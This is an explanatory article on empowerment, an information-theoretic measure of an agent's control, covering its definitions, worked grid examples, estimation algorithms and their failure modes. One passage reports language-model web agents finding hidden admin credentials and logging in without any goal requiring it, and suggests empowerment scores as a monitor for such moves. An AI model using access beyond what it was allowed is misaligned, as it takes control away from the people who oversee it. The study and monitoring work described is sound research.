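# Empowerment objectives for AI agents, and what they do to other agents' autonomy, repair and self-modification

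## What empowerment measures and whose options it can count

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent later perceives. An agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a program in a simulated world. A prisoner in a cell has less empowerment than a traveller at a crossroads, whatever either of them wants. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced the measure as a candidate for an all-purpose drive in animals. Computer scientists have since used it as a reward for artificial agents, at first for increasing the agent's own empowerment and more recently for increasing that of a person the agent assists.

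When several agents share a world, one that increases its own options may reduce those of others, and one that increases its user's options may reduce a bystander's. If agents can also repair or modify one another, a gain in empowerment might give them a reason to do so, or to accept such changes to themselves. Whether any of this happens depends on exactly what the measure counts.

### A utility that needs no stated goal

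An engineer who builds an adaptive system usually writes a utility function, a rule that scores situations so that the system can prefer some to others. Each new machine or task needs a new rule. Animals adapt without an engineer, and evolution can hardly have tuned their response to every situation. A second paper of 2005, *Empowerment*, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, explains that evolution's feedback comes largely through death and that populations are too small to try out every behaviour.

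Klyubin and colleagues therefore looked for a utility that is local, so that an animal can evaluate it from its own recent surroundings, and universal, so that one definition applies to any body in any niche. They noticed that many things worth having give their owner more options. Sugar lets a bacterium live longer and reach more places, rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money lets a person do more things. Players of the board game Othello improved a great deal once they began to count "mobility", the number of moves open to them. Klyubin and colleagues summed up this idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

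*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) makes the same point with a question about a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they reach that preference without simulating their lives with and without it.

### From the loop to the channel

The definition starts from a loop between the agent and the world. At each time step $t$, the agent has a sensor state $S_t$ and takes an action $A_t$; everything else, including the environment, has a state $R_t$. The action and the current state of the world determine the world's next state, possibly with some randomness, and the agent's next sensor reading comes from that new state. An action can therefore affect a later sensor reading only through the world. Klyubin and colleagues treat this route as a communication channel in which the agent sends a message with its actions and receives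 it, possibly garbled, with its sensors.

Information theory supplies the units. The entropy of a variable $X$ is the average uncertainty about its value,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among eight equally likely values has 3 bits, and a certainty has none. The conditional entropy $H(X\mid Y)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains on average for someone who knows $Y$. Mutual information is the difference, or how many bits, on average, one variable tells about the other:

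$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

If an agent sets a two-position lever by tossing a fair coin, and a lamp always follows the lever, the lever and lamp share 1 bit of mutual information. They share 0.53 bits if the lamp follows the lever only nine times in ten, and none if the lamp flickers at random. The mutual information is also zero if the lever works perfectly but the agent always pushes the lever up, because the lever's position then has no entropy. Yet the agent could have controlled the lamp at any time.

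Channel capacity removes this dependence on habit. It is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Capacity depends only on the channel. Unlike mutual information, it also has a direction. The lamp's state gives as much information about the lever that controls it as the lever's position gives about the lamp, but someone can freely set only the lever.

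Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next $n$ actions to its sensor reading after those $n$ steps. For a given starting state $s$,

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_t,\dots,a_{t+n-1})} I(A_t,\dots,A_{t+n-1};\,S_{t+n}\mid s).$$

The first 2005 paper writes the formula without $s$. An agent needs a value for each place to compare them, and *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) developed the version with $s$, called contextual empowerment.

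Empowerment can be written as $H(S_{t+n}) - H(S_{t+n}\mid A)$, where $A$ is the whole action sequence. As Kiefer (2025) explains in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, the first term measures the variety of outcomes the agent can bring about, and the second subtracts the part due to chance. A casino offers many outcomes but little empowerment, because they depend mostly on chance. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same perception has zero bits of empowerment. If we assume that every action has the same effect after death, a dead agent also has zero, so an agent that maximises empowerment will avoid predators without being told to.

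### A five-by-five grid

Let an agent live on a grid of 25 cells. It can step up, down, left or right, or stay; a step into the wall leaves it where it is. It perceives its own position, and the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which one measures empowerment, is 2. Nothing happens by chance here, so each action sequence leads to one definite cell and empowerment is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells within reach. These are the counts for every starting cell:

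| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Row 3 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Row 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| Row 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 |

The agent has $\log_2 6 = 2.58$ bits of empowerment in a corner and $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits at the centre. The value at the centre matches the formula Klyubin and colleagues gave for $n$ steps on a grid without walls, $\log_2(2n^2+2n+1)$. An agent that starts in a corner and always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest empowerment reaches the centre in four moves and stays there.

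The maximum in the definition matters even in this small case. The 25 two-step sequences lead to only 13 destinations, and five of the sequences end where they began. An agent at the centre that picks each sequence with equal probability therefore lands on some cells more often than others, and its actions share 3.54 bits of information with its final position. To reach the full 3.70 bits, it must weight the sequences so that all 13 cells are equally likely.

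Whether the centre is a good place to wait for a task depends on the tasks. Salge and colleagues hypothesised that empowerment is useful for many goals. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved part of this hypothesis in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They showed that in worlds with finitely many states, a state's empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent there can adapt to a reward it learns of only later, provided that the rewards come from a distribution with no favoured direction. They showed that this guarantee fails when some directions are more likely than others. For example, the centre is a bad place to wait if food always appears in the same corner of the grid. They also proved that in continuous worlds, a state of arbitrarily high empowerment can allow arbitrarily little adaptation.

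### Options held and options used

The agent that has reached the centre and stays there for good has 3.70 bits of empowerment, even though no information passes from its actions to its position. People often confuse empowerment with the information that actually passes between the two.

Potential empowerment is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and later states, taken over all ways of acting. It depends on the agent's situation, not its actual behaviour, and is what "empowerment" means here when used alone. Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour, and it is zero for the agent that sits at the centre. Ji and colleagues trace the distinction to Capdepuy's *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010). In their example, a hiker who climbs to the summit and stays there, with every trail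 open below, has maximised potential empowerment, while one who sets off from the summit down a different trail each time is exercising effective empowerment.

When most people speak of an empowerment-maximising agent, they mean one that uses potential empowerment as its reward. The agent looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum of the empowerment of the states it visits, with later states discounted. Many learning methods described as empowerment optimisation optimise effective empowerment instead. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain that potential empowerment rates a state, while effective empowerment rates a set of policies from that state. Effective empowerment can never exceed potential empowerment, so a repertoire of learned behaviours gives a lower bound on the state's potential empowerment. Practical estimators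 use this bound.

### Plans fixed in advance and plans that react

The 2005 formula measures open-loop empowerment, which counts sequences of actions that the agent fixes before it starts. Closed-loop empowerment counts policies that react to what happens along the way.

Open-loop and closed-loop empowerment are equal in the grid because nothing unexpected ever happens there, but they can differ when chance is involved. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, and a coin toss at the first step decides which button will switch it on and which will switch it off. The agent sees the result and presses a button at the second step. Empowerment is measured only over the lamp's final state. If the agent had to choose a button before the toss, the lamp would come on half the time whichever button it chose, so open-loop empowerment is zero. With the policies "press the button that switches it on" and "press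 the other one", the agent controls the final state every time, so closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit.

A policy of this kind, selected by an index, is a skill: one "message" that the agent can send into the future. Empowerment is then the capacity of the channel from the skill's index to the later state. There is also a formulation without skills. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, maximise the directed information

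$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\,S_t\mid S_{0:t-1}),$$

which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far tell about the next state beyond what the earlier states already told. Their version counts the whole path and not only its end, and it is never smaller than the open-loop value. For agents that live among other agents the closed-loop form seems the better default, since much of what people can do depends on being able to answer what others have just done.

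### Only what the agent can perceive counts

The second 2005 paper judges an agent's actions only by their effect on the agent's own sensors. It defends this choice with the example of a patient who can make a particular neuron fire at will. A neurosurgeon may notice this ability, but it gives the patient no empowerment if the patient never perceives the result, directly or indirectly.

The first paper shows how much that decision matters. On a grid without walls, an agent with a horizon of 5 has 5.93 bits of empowerment everywhere. When Klyubin and colleagues added an immovable box, it blocked some paths, and empowerment near it fell to as low as 5.86 bits. With a box the agent could push, empowerment near the box rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. But when the agent had no sensor for the pushable box,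 empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box.

The formula does not distinguish a box from another agent. Anything an agent can push, and can see that it has pushed, adds to its count of options.

Empowerment depends on perception in a second way when an agent computes its own. The agent uses a model of the world that can be wrong, so its estimate can differ from the influence it really has. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the estimate subjective empowerment and the real influence objective empowerment. An assistant that estimates a person's options faces the same difficulty, but it has to model the person's sensors instead of its own.

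### Whose options, over which variables, how far ahead

Anyone who turns the measure into an objective has to settle some things that the formula leaves open.

One is whose channel to measure. An agent can maximise its own empowerment, another agent's, or a weighted sum of several. Measuring another's requires an assumption about everybody else's conduct, since what a person can do depends on what the machines nearby will do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold the robot's policy $\pi_r$ fixed and average over its actions $a_r$, which gives the channel that the person, acting with $a_h$, actually faces:

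$$p(s'\mid s,a_h) = \sum_{a_r}\pi_r(a_r\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a_h,a_r).$$

If a person stands at the centre of the five-by-five grid and a robot parks in the cell directly above, the person loses that cell and the one behind it. That leaves 11 cells, and the person's empowerment falls from 3.70 bits to 3.46. The change comes entirely from the robot's policy, since the person's body and wishes have not changed.

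The designer must also choose which variables count as outcomes. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a matrix called the sensor selects the components of the future state that an agent seeks to control. When Ji and colleagues trained agents in Crafter, a survival game in which a character gathers materials and fends off enemies, they measured empowerment over the character's inventory and left out health, hunger and thirst. A measure that included health would have credited the agent for learning to lower the character's health, since full control over health includes the ability to reduce it. The restriction works, but it relies on some of the designer's judgement about what is worth controlling, and empowerment was attractive because it didn't require that judgement.

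Empowerment also depends on the horizon, the number of steps ahead over which it is measured. With a horizon of 1, the nine inner cells of the grid tie at 2.32 bits, so a maximiser has no reason to prefer the centre. With a horizon of 8, every cell can reach every other, so all 25 tie at 4.64 bits and the agent has no reason to move. The centre alone has the highest value only at horizons of 2, 3 and 4, because from 5 onwards the four cells next to it can also reach the whole grid. Klyubin and colleagues describe the horizon as the measure's foresight, since an object that the agent could manipulate adds nothing until the horizon is long enough to reach it, and then the value jumps. Some recent work replaces the fixed number of steps with a random stopping time, so that a discount factor sets how far ahead the measure extends. This makes the cutoff gradual, but someone still has to choose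 the discount factor.

### Autonomy, repair and self-modification

Autonomy here means an agent's ability to determine outcomes through its own choices, including choices about what it will become. Empowerment captures a good part of this, because an agent with only one reachable future cannot change the outcome, however freely it deliberates.

A count of reachable futures leaves out who chooses among them. Klyubin and colleagues say that potential empowerment disregards actual behaviour, and they suggest imagining the agent with its controller removed and studying the "empty shell". Replacing the controller therefore doesn't change potential empowerment. An agent at the centre of the grid still has 3.70 bits after an intruder overwrites its preferences. Effective empowerment does depend on behaviour, but not on its origin, so two agents that act alike get the same score even if one follows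 its own judgement and the other follows a program that somebody else installed. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* treats autonomy as a system's capacity to govern itself by its own internal norms, and neither form of empowerment includes a term for such norms.

Repair means restoring sensors, actuators or processing that an agent had and lost. If the agent at the centre can no longer move up or left, it can reach 6 cells and has 2.58 bits of empowerment, and a repair would restore 1.12 bits. If instead its sensor fails so that it perceives only its column, it can distinguish five outcomes, and repairing the sensor would restore 1.38 bits. Damage to processing doesn't lower potential empowerment, which is the maximum over all action sequences, whether or not the agent can still produce them. An agent that can no longer plan therefore scores as well as a healthy one. The damage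 lowers only effective empowerment, or a version that restricts the maximum to policies the agent can still carry out.

Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to its own body, policy or goals. An agent that mends its own motor is both modifying and repairing itself, while one that adds a diagonal step it never had is only modifying itself. The second 2005 paper named two ways to raise empowerment: changing sensors and actuators, and moving to a better place. It also said that where sensing uses resources and there is no light, empowerment as a measure of fitness favours the loss of eyes. Such changes to the body alter the channel. A change of policy or goals does not, so the potential empowerment of every state stays the same. An agent that maximises only potential empowerment will therefore take account of losing an arm, but it will take account of losing its goals only if the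 new ones would lead it to states with fewer options.

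## How to compute or estimate empowerment

The five-by-five grid is small enough to compute empowerment by hand, but most worlds are larger. The method to use depends on how many states a world has and how random it is. Exact methods exist for small worlds, while in large ones researchers estimate empowerment. Most of these estimates are lower bounds, so a low value can mean that the agent has little empowerment or that the estimator is poor.

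### Counting in worlds without chance

When chance plays no part, as on the grid, one only has to count the outcomes an agent can bring about and tell apart. A program can do this without trying every action sequence. It lists the states one action away from the start, then the states one action away from those, and drops duplicates at every step. On the grid with a horizon of 8, there are 390,625 action sequences, but the list never exceeds 25 cells.

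After the last step, the program merges all states that give the same sensor reading and counts what remains. Merging earlier could make the count too low, because two corridors that look the same at the third step may lead to different rooms by the fifth.

Counting reachable states doesn't measure empowerment correctly when actions can fail. One action sequence can then lead to several outcomes, several sequences can lead to the same outcome, and some outcomes are better evidence than others of what the agent did. Channel capacity accounts for this, but computing it requires the probability of each outcome for each action sequence.

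### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for small noisy worlds

Suppose a lamp comes on with probability 0.5 when an agent presses a lever and stays dark otherwise. If the agent presses the lever half the time, the lamp comes on a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Knowing the action leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the lamp, because one bit remains after a press and none remains otherwise. The difference, 0.311 bits, is the mutual information between the action and the lamp's state.

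The agent can do slightly better by pressing less. A lit lamp proves that the agent pressed, but a dark one is ambiguous, and every failed press makes it more so. In discrete worlds, the standard way to find the best balance is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, as Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, note. It needs the probability $p(s'\mid a)$ of every outcome after every action, and a first guess at the action probabilities $p(a)$. It then repeats two steps:

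1. For each outcome, use Bayes' rule to compute how likely each action is to have caused it:
$$q(a\mid s') = \frac{p(a)\,p(s'\mid a)}{\sum_{b} p(b)\,p(s'\mid b)}.$$
2. Give each action a new probability proportional to
$$w(a) = 2^{\sum_{s'} p(s'\mid a)\log_2 q(a\mid s')}.$$

The exponent measures how well an observer can identify the action from its result alone, so actions that are easy to identify become more likely.

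Start with pressing and not pressing equally likely. A lit lamp then means a press with certainty, and a dark lamp means a press with probability 1/3. Each result follows a press half the time, so the weight of pressing is $\sqrt{1\times 1/3} = 0.577$. Leaving the lever alone always gives a dark lamp, so its weight is 2/3, or 0.667. The two weights add up to 1.244, and dividing by that sum gives pressing a new probability of 0.464. Further rounds continue in the same direction:

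| Round | Probability of pressing | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 |

At 0.4 the weights are 0.5 and 0.75. Dividing the first weight by their sum, 1.25, gives 0.4 again, so the iteration has converged. The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of that sum, $\log_2 1.25 = 0.322$ bits.

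Each round of the algorithm also limits how far the current estimate can be from the capacity. Each action's score is the difference, in bits, between its results and the average results. In the first round, pressing the lever scores 0.208 and leaving it alone scores 0.415. The capacity always lies between the average score, 0.311 here, and the highest one. At the optimum both actions score 0.322, so there is no reason to give either more weight.

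If other agents share the world, we have to assume how they behave and include this in the outcome probabilities, but the iteration stays the same. The size of the table of outcome probabilities is a harder problem, because the table needs a row for every action sequence, and an agent with five actions and a horizon of 20 has about 95 trillion of them. An agent that uses empowerment to choose its next move needs such a table for every state it might move to, although it never carries out most of the sequences.

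The table also gives only the open-loop value. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani derived equations for an exact closed-loop value, which applies to agents that react as they go. They call it process empowerment and tested it on tasks such as crossing a bridge in gusty wind, where an agent has to correct its course. The method so far covers only discrete worlds.

### A lower bound from recognising skills

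Nobody can write down the outcome probabilities for a robot with a camera, but an engineer can let the robot act and train a neural network classifier to assign a probability to each skill that might have produced a given outcome. This classifier, $q(z\mid s')$, replaces Bayes' rule in the first step of Blahut–Arimoto.

The bound follows from the definition of mutual information. For a skill index $Z$ and an outcome $S'$,

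$$I(Z;S') = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S') = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(Z\mid S')].$$

The true probabilities $p(z\mid s')$ are unknown. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 q$ gives

$$I(Z;S') = H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(Z\mid S')] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid S')\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid S')\big)\big].$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

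$$I(Z;S') \ge H(Z) + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 q(Z\mid S')].$$

The two sides are equal when the classifier outputs exactly the probabilities given by Bayes' rule, as *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) also states.

With eight equally likely skills, $H(Z)$ is 3 bits. If $\log_2 q$ for the correct skill averages −1, the bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the same as for four equally likely skills that are never confused. A classifier that assigns 1/8 to every skill averages −3, so the bound is 0. A classifier that gives the correct skill very low probability can make the bound negative, even though mutual information can't be negative.

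A bound of 2 bits instead of 3 may mean either that the skills overlap or that they are distinct but the classifier has not learned to tell them apart. Training the classifier further while keeping the skills fixed helps distinguish the two cases.

Even a perfect classifier measures only the agent's current skills, so it can underestimate empowerment if a better set is possible. In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) criticise many earlier estimators because the information in an agent's current behaviour can be a very weak lower bound on what it could achieve. The usual solution is to improve the skills as well. The agent receives a reward when the classifier recognises its skill, so it learns more distinct skills, and the classifier then trains on the new behaviour.

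The skills' probabilities don't require such a search. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues prove that choosing uniformly among skills loses nothing, because several skills can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent can press the lever 40% of the time by choosing uniformly among five skills, two of which press it.

Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that it is usually easier to recognise the action from the outcome than to predict the outcome from the action, because many states can follow a given one but few actions could have caused a particular transition.

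Belikov also gives two examples of how a careless choice of variables makes the estimate wrong. In one, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. A display stays at 0 until both choices are made, then shows 1 if they differed. If the agent chooses at random, neither choice alone gives any information about the next reading, so the one-step values add up to zero. The two choices together determine the last reading, so they give 1 bit of information about it.

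In the other example, a dealer stacks cards and a robot waves left for red and right for black. The final stack reveals every wave, so after $k$ cards, the waves and the stack share $k$ bits of information, although the robot never affected a card. Skills avoid this error if the agent samples the skill index before the dealer places the first card. The cards are then independent of the index, so the mutual information between the index and the stack is zero.

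### Earlier estimators for continuous worlds

Jung, Polani and Stone extended empowerment to continuous worlds in *Empowerment for continuous agent–environment systems* (2011). Several later methods have relied on a special case in which the capacity has a formula: the state responds in proportion to the agent's actions, with Gaussian noise on top. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, approximate the world around the agent's current state in this way. In bits, their formula is

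$$C = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \sigma_i = P}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2(1+\rho_i\sigma_i),$$

where $\rho_i$ is how strongly the state responds to a push in direction $i$, and $\sigma_i$ is the share of the agent's limited power $P$ that goes into that direction. A procedure called water-filling finds the best division. It puts power into the most responsive direction first and turns to a weaker one only when the returns have fallen far enough.

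With responses of 4 and 1 and a power of 0.5, all the power goes into the first direction and the capacity is 0.79 bits. With a power of 1, the best split is 0.875 to the first direction and 0.125 to the second, and the capacity is 1.17 bits. The method assumes weak controls and a good model of the dynamics. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues used it to build a controller that balanced an inverted pendulum without any reward for doing so.

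Mohamed and Rezende applied neural networks to the problem in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015). Their method, which later papers call VIM, applies the variational bound to fixed action sequences. One network infers the sequence from the first and last states, and another learns which sequences to propose. The best proposals follow the same rule as the second step of Blahut–Arimoto, but the sum of the weights has too many terms to compute. A network therefore learns to approximate the sum's logarithm, which is the empowerment estimate, as in the lever example.

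*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, by Zhao, Lu, Abbeel and Tiomkin, introduces LatentGCE, which learns an encoding of states and actions in which the response is linear and the noise is Gaussian, then applies a formula like the one above. LatentGCE also measures only open-loop empowerment.

Massari, Biehl and colleagues (2021), in *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*, used an approximation that needs less computation. They trained one network to predict the next sensor reading from the current one, and a second that also received the action. The reward was how much knowing the action improved the prediction. This tracks empowerment only under three assumptions: that the two networks' internal codes are interchangeable, that the difference in their errors approximates a difference in information, and that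 raising the resulting quantity also raises the mutual information between action and outcome.

The agent learned significantly faster than a standard baseline in two of three grid worlds with a single, distant reward, and no faster in the third. This is some evidence for empowerment as a drive to explore, but it doesn't show that the empowerment estimate was accurate.

### Scaling Empowered Agents

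By 2026, good methods existed for learning skills in large simulated worlds, but they optimised effective empowerment, usually from one fixed starting state. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues use such skills to estimate potential empowerment in every state the agent visits. In their algorithm, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), the lower bound on a state's empowerment rises with the number of skills the agent can distinguishably carry out from that state.

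SEE trains two policies. The skill policy receives a skill vector $z$ and learns to act so that $z$ can be inferred from the outcome. The potential policy receives no skill vector, and its reward at each state is that state's estimated empowerment. In every episode, the potential policy acts for the first 100 steps. The agent then draws a random skill and follows it for the rest of the episode, so it learns skills in the states the potential policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the same starting state, the agent still learned meaningful skills there, but in two of the continuous tasks the potential policy no longer reliably found high-empowerment states.

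A contrastive classifier, one that learns to pick the true match out of a group of random alternatives, connects the two policies. It receives the state $s_0$ in which the skill began and a later state $s_+$, and must identify the skill that led from one to the other. The score for a skill is

$$f(s_0,s_+,z) = \frac{1}{\tau}\, z\cdot\big(\phi(s_+)-\phi(s_0)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a learned encoding of states and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.1. A skill scores highly if the encoded state has moved in the direction of its vector. To turn the score into an estimate of $\log\big(q(z\mid s_0,s_+)/p(z)\big)$, whose average is the variational bound, SEE subtracts a normalising term computed from random skills. The skill policy receives the result as a reward at each step. Averaging the expected total reward over eight random skills gives the empowerment estimate for a state.

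The subtracted term makes the estimate valid but discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues therefore leave it out for the first 30% of training and introduce it gradually until it has full weight at 80%.

SEE was run in three simulated settings. In the first, an ant-like robot shares a walled arena with a ball. This setting was run twice, with different variables as the outcome. In the second, BuilderBench, a gripper shares a play area with three cubes. The third is Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter with 17 actions and 1,345 numbers in each observation.

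| Task | Variables that count as the outcome | Potential policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | All 42, including joint angles and positions | Walks to the middle of the arena and stays | Spread out across the arena |
| AntSoccer | Position of the ball | Goes to the ball | Kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | Positions of the three cubes | Moves behind the cubes and waits | Knock them in different directions |
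| Craftax-Classic | Inventory | Gathers materials, builds a crafting table, makes tools | Mine, build and make further tools |

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with VIM and LatentGCE in the continuous tasks. Neither baseline had complete public code, so they wrote their own versions. In two simple test worlds, these reproduced the behaviour that Zhao and colleagues had reported. In Ant, both baselines barely moved. In AntSoccer, they didn't consistently approach the ball, and LatentGCE sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the agent can do less with it. In BuilderBench, they disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them. SEE consistently reached the middle, the ball and the cubes across five training runs.

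In Craftax-Classic, the agent reached 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps. Ji and colleagues report that the best earlier method for exploring without external rewards reached about 5.5 with the same amount of training. The comparison somewhat favours SEE, because training its classifier took 0.9 uncounted simulated steps for every counted one. In these extra steps, the program copied game states and tried out fresh skills from each copy. A robot could not copy its world in this way. The variant that doesn't copy states also earned many achievements, but its empowerment estimates collapsed.

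The agents also showed behaviour that researchers had long predicted from theory. In Crafter, they collected wood and saplings, made tools and fought off or dodged zombies and skeletons. Early in training, some enclosed themselves at night in a "house" of plants and crafting tables. The examples are selected episodes, so they show that such building occurs in every training run but not how often. An agent rewarded only for staying alive did not learn the more complex crafting, so survival alone does not explain the tool-making.

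When Ji and colleagues left out the normalising term throughout training, the agent achieved its best score in Crafter, more than 9 achievements, even though its reward was no longer an estimate of empowerment. The agent's success in Crafter apparently depends more on the drive towards distinct skills than on accurate empowerment estimates.

### Estimates from records of behaviour

SEE has to run the agent many millions of times. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) works from records instead. The agents are programs in which a language model reads text and chooses actions, such as clicking a link or calling a software tool. The paper estimates effective empowerment, which is how much information an action carries about a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits.

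EELMA estimates empowerment from records of what an agent read, what it did and what it read a random number of steps later. A text encoder turns these into vectors, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" are close together. EELMA then trains two contrastive scores, using a pair of encoders taken from work on assistants. One score measures how well the later text fits the earlier text alone, and the other measures how well it fits the earlier text and the action together. The empowerment estimate is the average difference between the two scores.

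Effective empowerment depends on what the agent does, so the records must contain varied behaviour. Song and colleagues obtained this variety by giving the agents many different goals.

EELMA's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the true values in text versions of a grid world and of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values could be computed directly. Direct counting broke down when the observations were randomly reworded, because it treats every new sentence as a new state. Its typical error in the grid world was 0.302 bits, against 0.048 for EELMA. As the puzzles got harder, the agents used a smaller share of the maximum possible empowerment, computed with Blahut–Arimoto. Removing the instruction to reason before acting reduced effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid world and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

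Song and colleagues then ran four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of real websites. Estimated empowerment rose with task reward in three of the four domains, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The two were unrelated in the shopping domain, where tasks require reasoning about prices and the agents already had plenty of control over the pages.

A customer-service test called τ-bench gave opposite results in its two parts. On airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74, and so did the reward. This is weak evidence, since three values fall into the right order by chance one time in six. On retail tasks, where all three models nearly always failed, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they invented many kinds of invalid tool call, each of which produced a different error message. These calls influenced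 what the agent read next but didn't help it complete the task.

In the most suggestive experiment, Song and colleagues hid the login details for a shop's administration panel on another page. One of the agents found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. The average empowerment score was 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for typing invalid ones. No goal or reward referred to the login, so a monitor could use such scores to flag moments when an agent gains unusual control. The evidence is clear only for passwords, because the scores for valid and invalid usernames did not differ significantly.

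EELMA measures what an agent's recorded behaviour achieves. Garg and colleagues try to recover potential empowerment from records, which is harder because the records don't show which skill, if any, the agent was following. Their method learns where each of $K$ invented skills would lead. Let $F_z(g;\,s,a)$ be the probability that an agent following skill $z$ is in state $g$ at a random later time, if it starts with action $a$ in state $s$. Then

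$$F_z(g;\,s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[F_z(g;\,s',a')\big] + (1-\gamma)\,[g=s],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action that the skill takes there, and $[g=s]$ is 1 if $g$ is the current state and 0 otherwise. Every recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ helps to train this relation, even if the agent had something else in mind. The method then adjusts the skills to make their predicted futures more distinct, while a penalty keeps them close to actions in the records. Garg and colleagues report that the resulting maps look right and that the estimate improves later exploration. The penalty has a price, because an option that nobody ever tried will hardly count.

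### How estimates go wrong and how to notice

In continuous worlds without noise, empowerment can be infinite, because an agent that can set a position to any number of decimal places can send any amount of information through it. Garg and colleagues show that in such a world, a skill-based estimate for $K$ skills reaches $\gamma\log_2 K$ as soon as no two skills pass through exactly the same state, however close together the skills stay. With eight skills and a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the estimate is 2.97 bits whether the agent crosses a room or barely moves.

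The remedy is to add noise, so that only differences larger than the noise count. Garg and colleagues add it to the actions, and Ji and colleagues add it to the states that the classifier receives. The amount is arbitrary, but *C-STEP* (2026) shows that it doesn't change the ranking of states when the noise is Gaussian and small. The capacity then splits into a term that depends on the state and a term that depends only on the noise, so halving the noise in one dimension adds 1 bit in every state. But the absolute number of bits has little meaning and isn't comparable across estimators with different noise.

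An overly flexible classifier causes a similar problem. When Ji and colleagues replaced their simple score with a more general network, the empowerment estimate in Ant rose while the agent's behaviour got worse. In AntSoccer, the ball reached 280 of the arena's 576 squares instead of 539. The classifier had learned to recognise skills from tiny changes. The rising estimate alone would have looked like progress, so Ji and colleagues also tracked plain measurements such as the distance to the ball.

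A contrastive estimate of empowerment can't exceed $\log_2 N$ bits when the classifier must find the true match among $N$ candidates, because the estimate equals $\log_2 N$ minus the classifier's error, which can't be negative. With 1,024 candidates, as in SEE's skill reward, the limit is 10 bits, so states with 12 and 20 bits of empowerment would look the same. If an estimate stays just below the limit and rises when one adds candidates, it reflects the batch size rather than the agent's control.

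EELMA's estimate can also be too high or too low. It is the difference between two scores that each come from a lower bound, and the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound. For example, the estimate for invalid credentials is −0.094 bits, but the true value can't be negative.

Poor coverage of actions is harder to spot. LatentGCE needs records of many different action sequences from states where empowerment is high, and in a large world an untrained agent seldom reaches those states. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, VIM's proposals became unstable, which led to worse data and then to worse proposals. VIM's estimates were very large at the start of training, when the agent could do almost nothing. Counting the distinct places an agent visits can reveal the problem. Another check is to run the estimator in a world small enough for Blahut–Arimoto and compare its estimates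 with the Blahut–Arimoto values.

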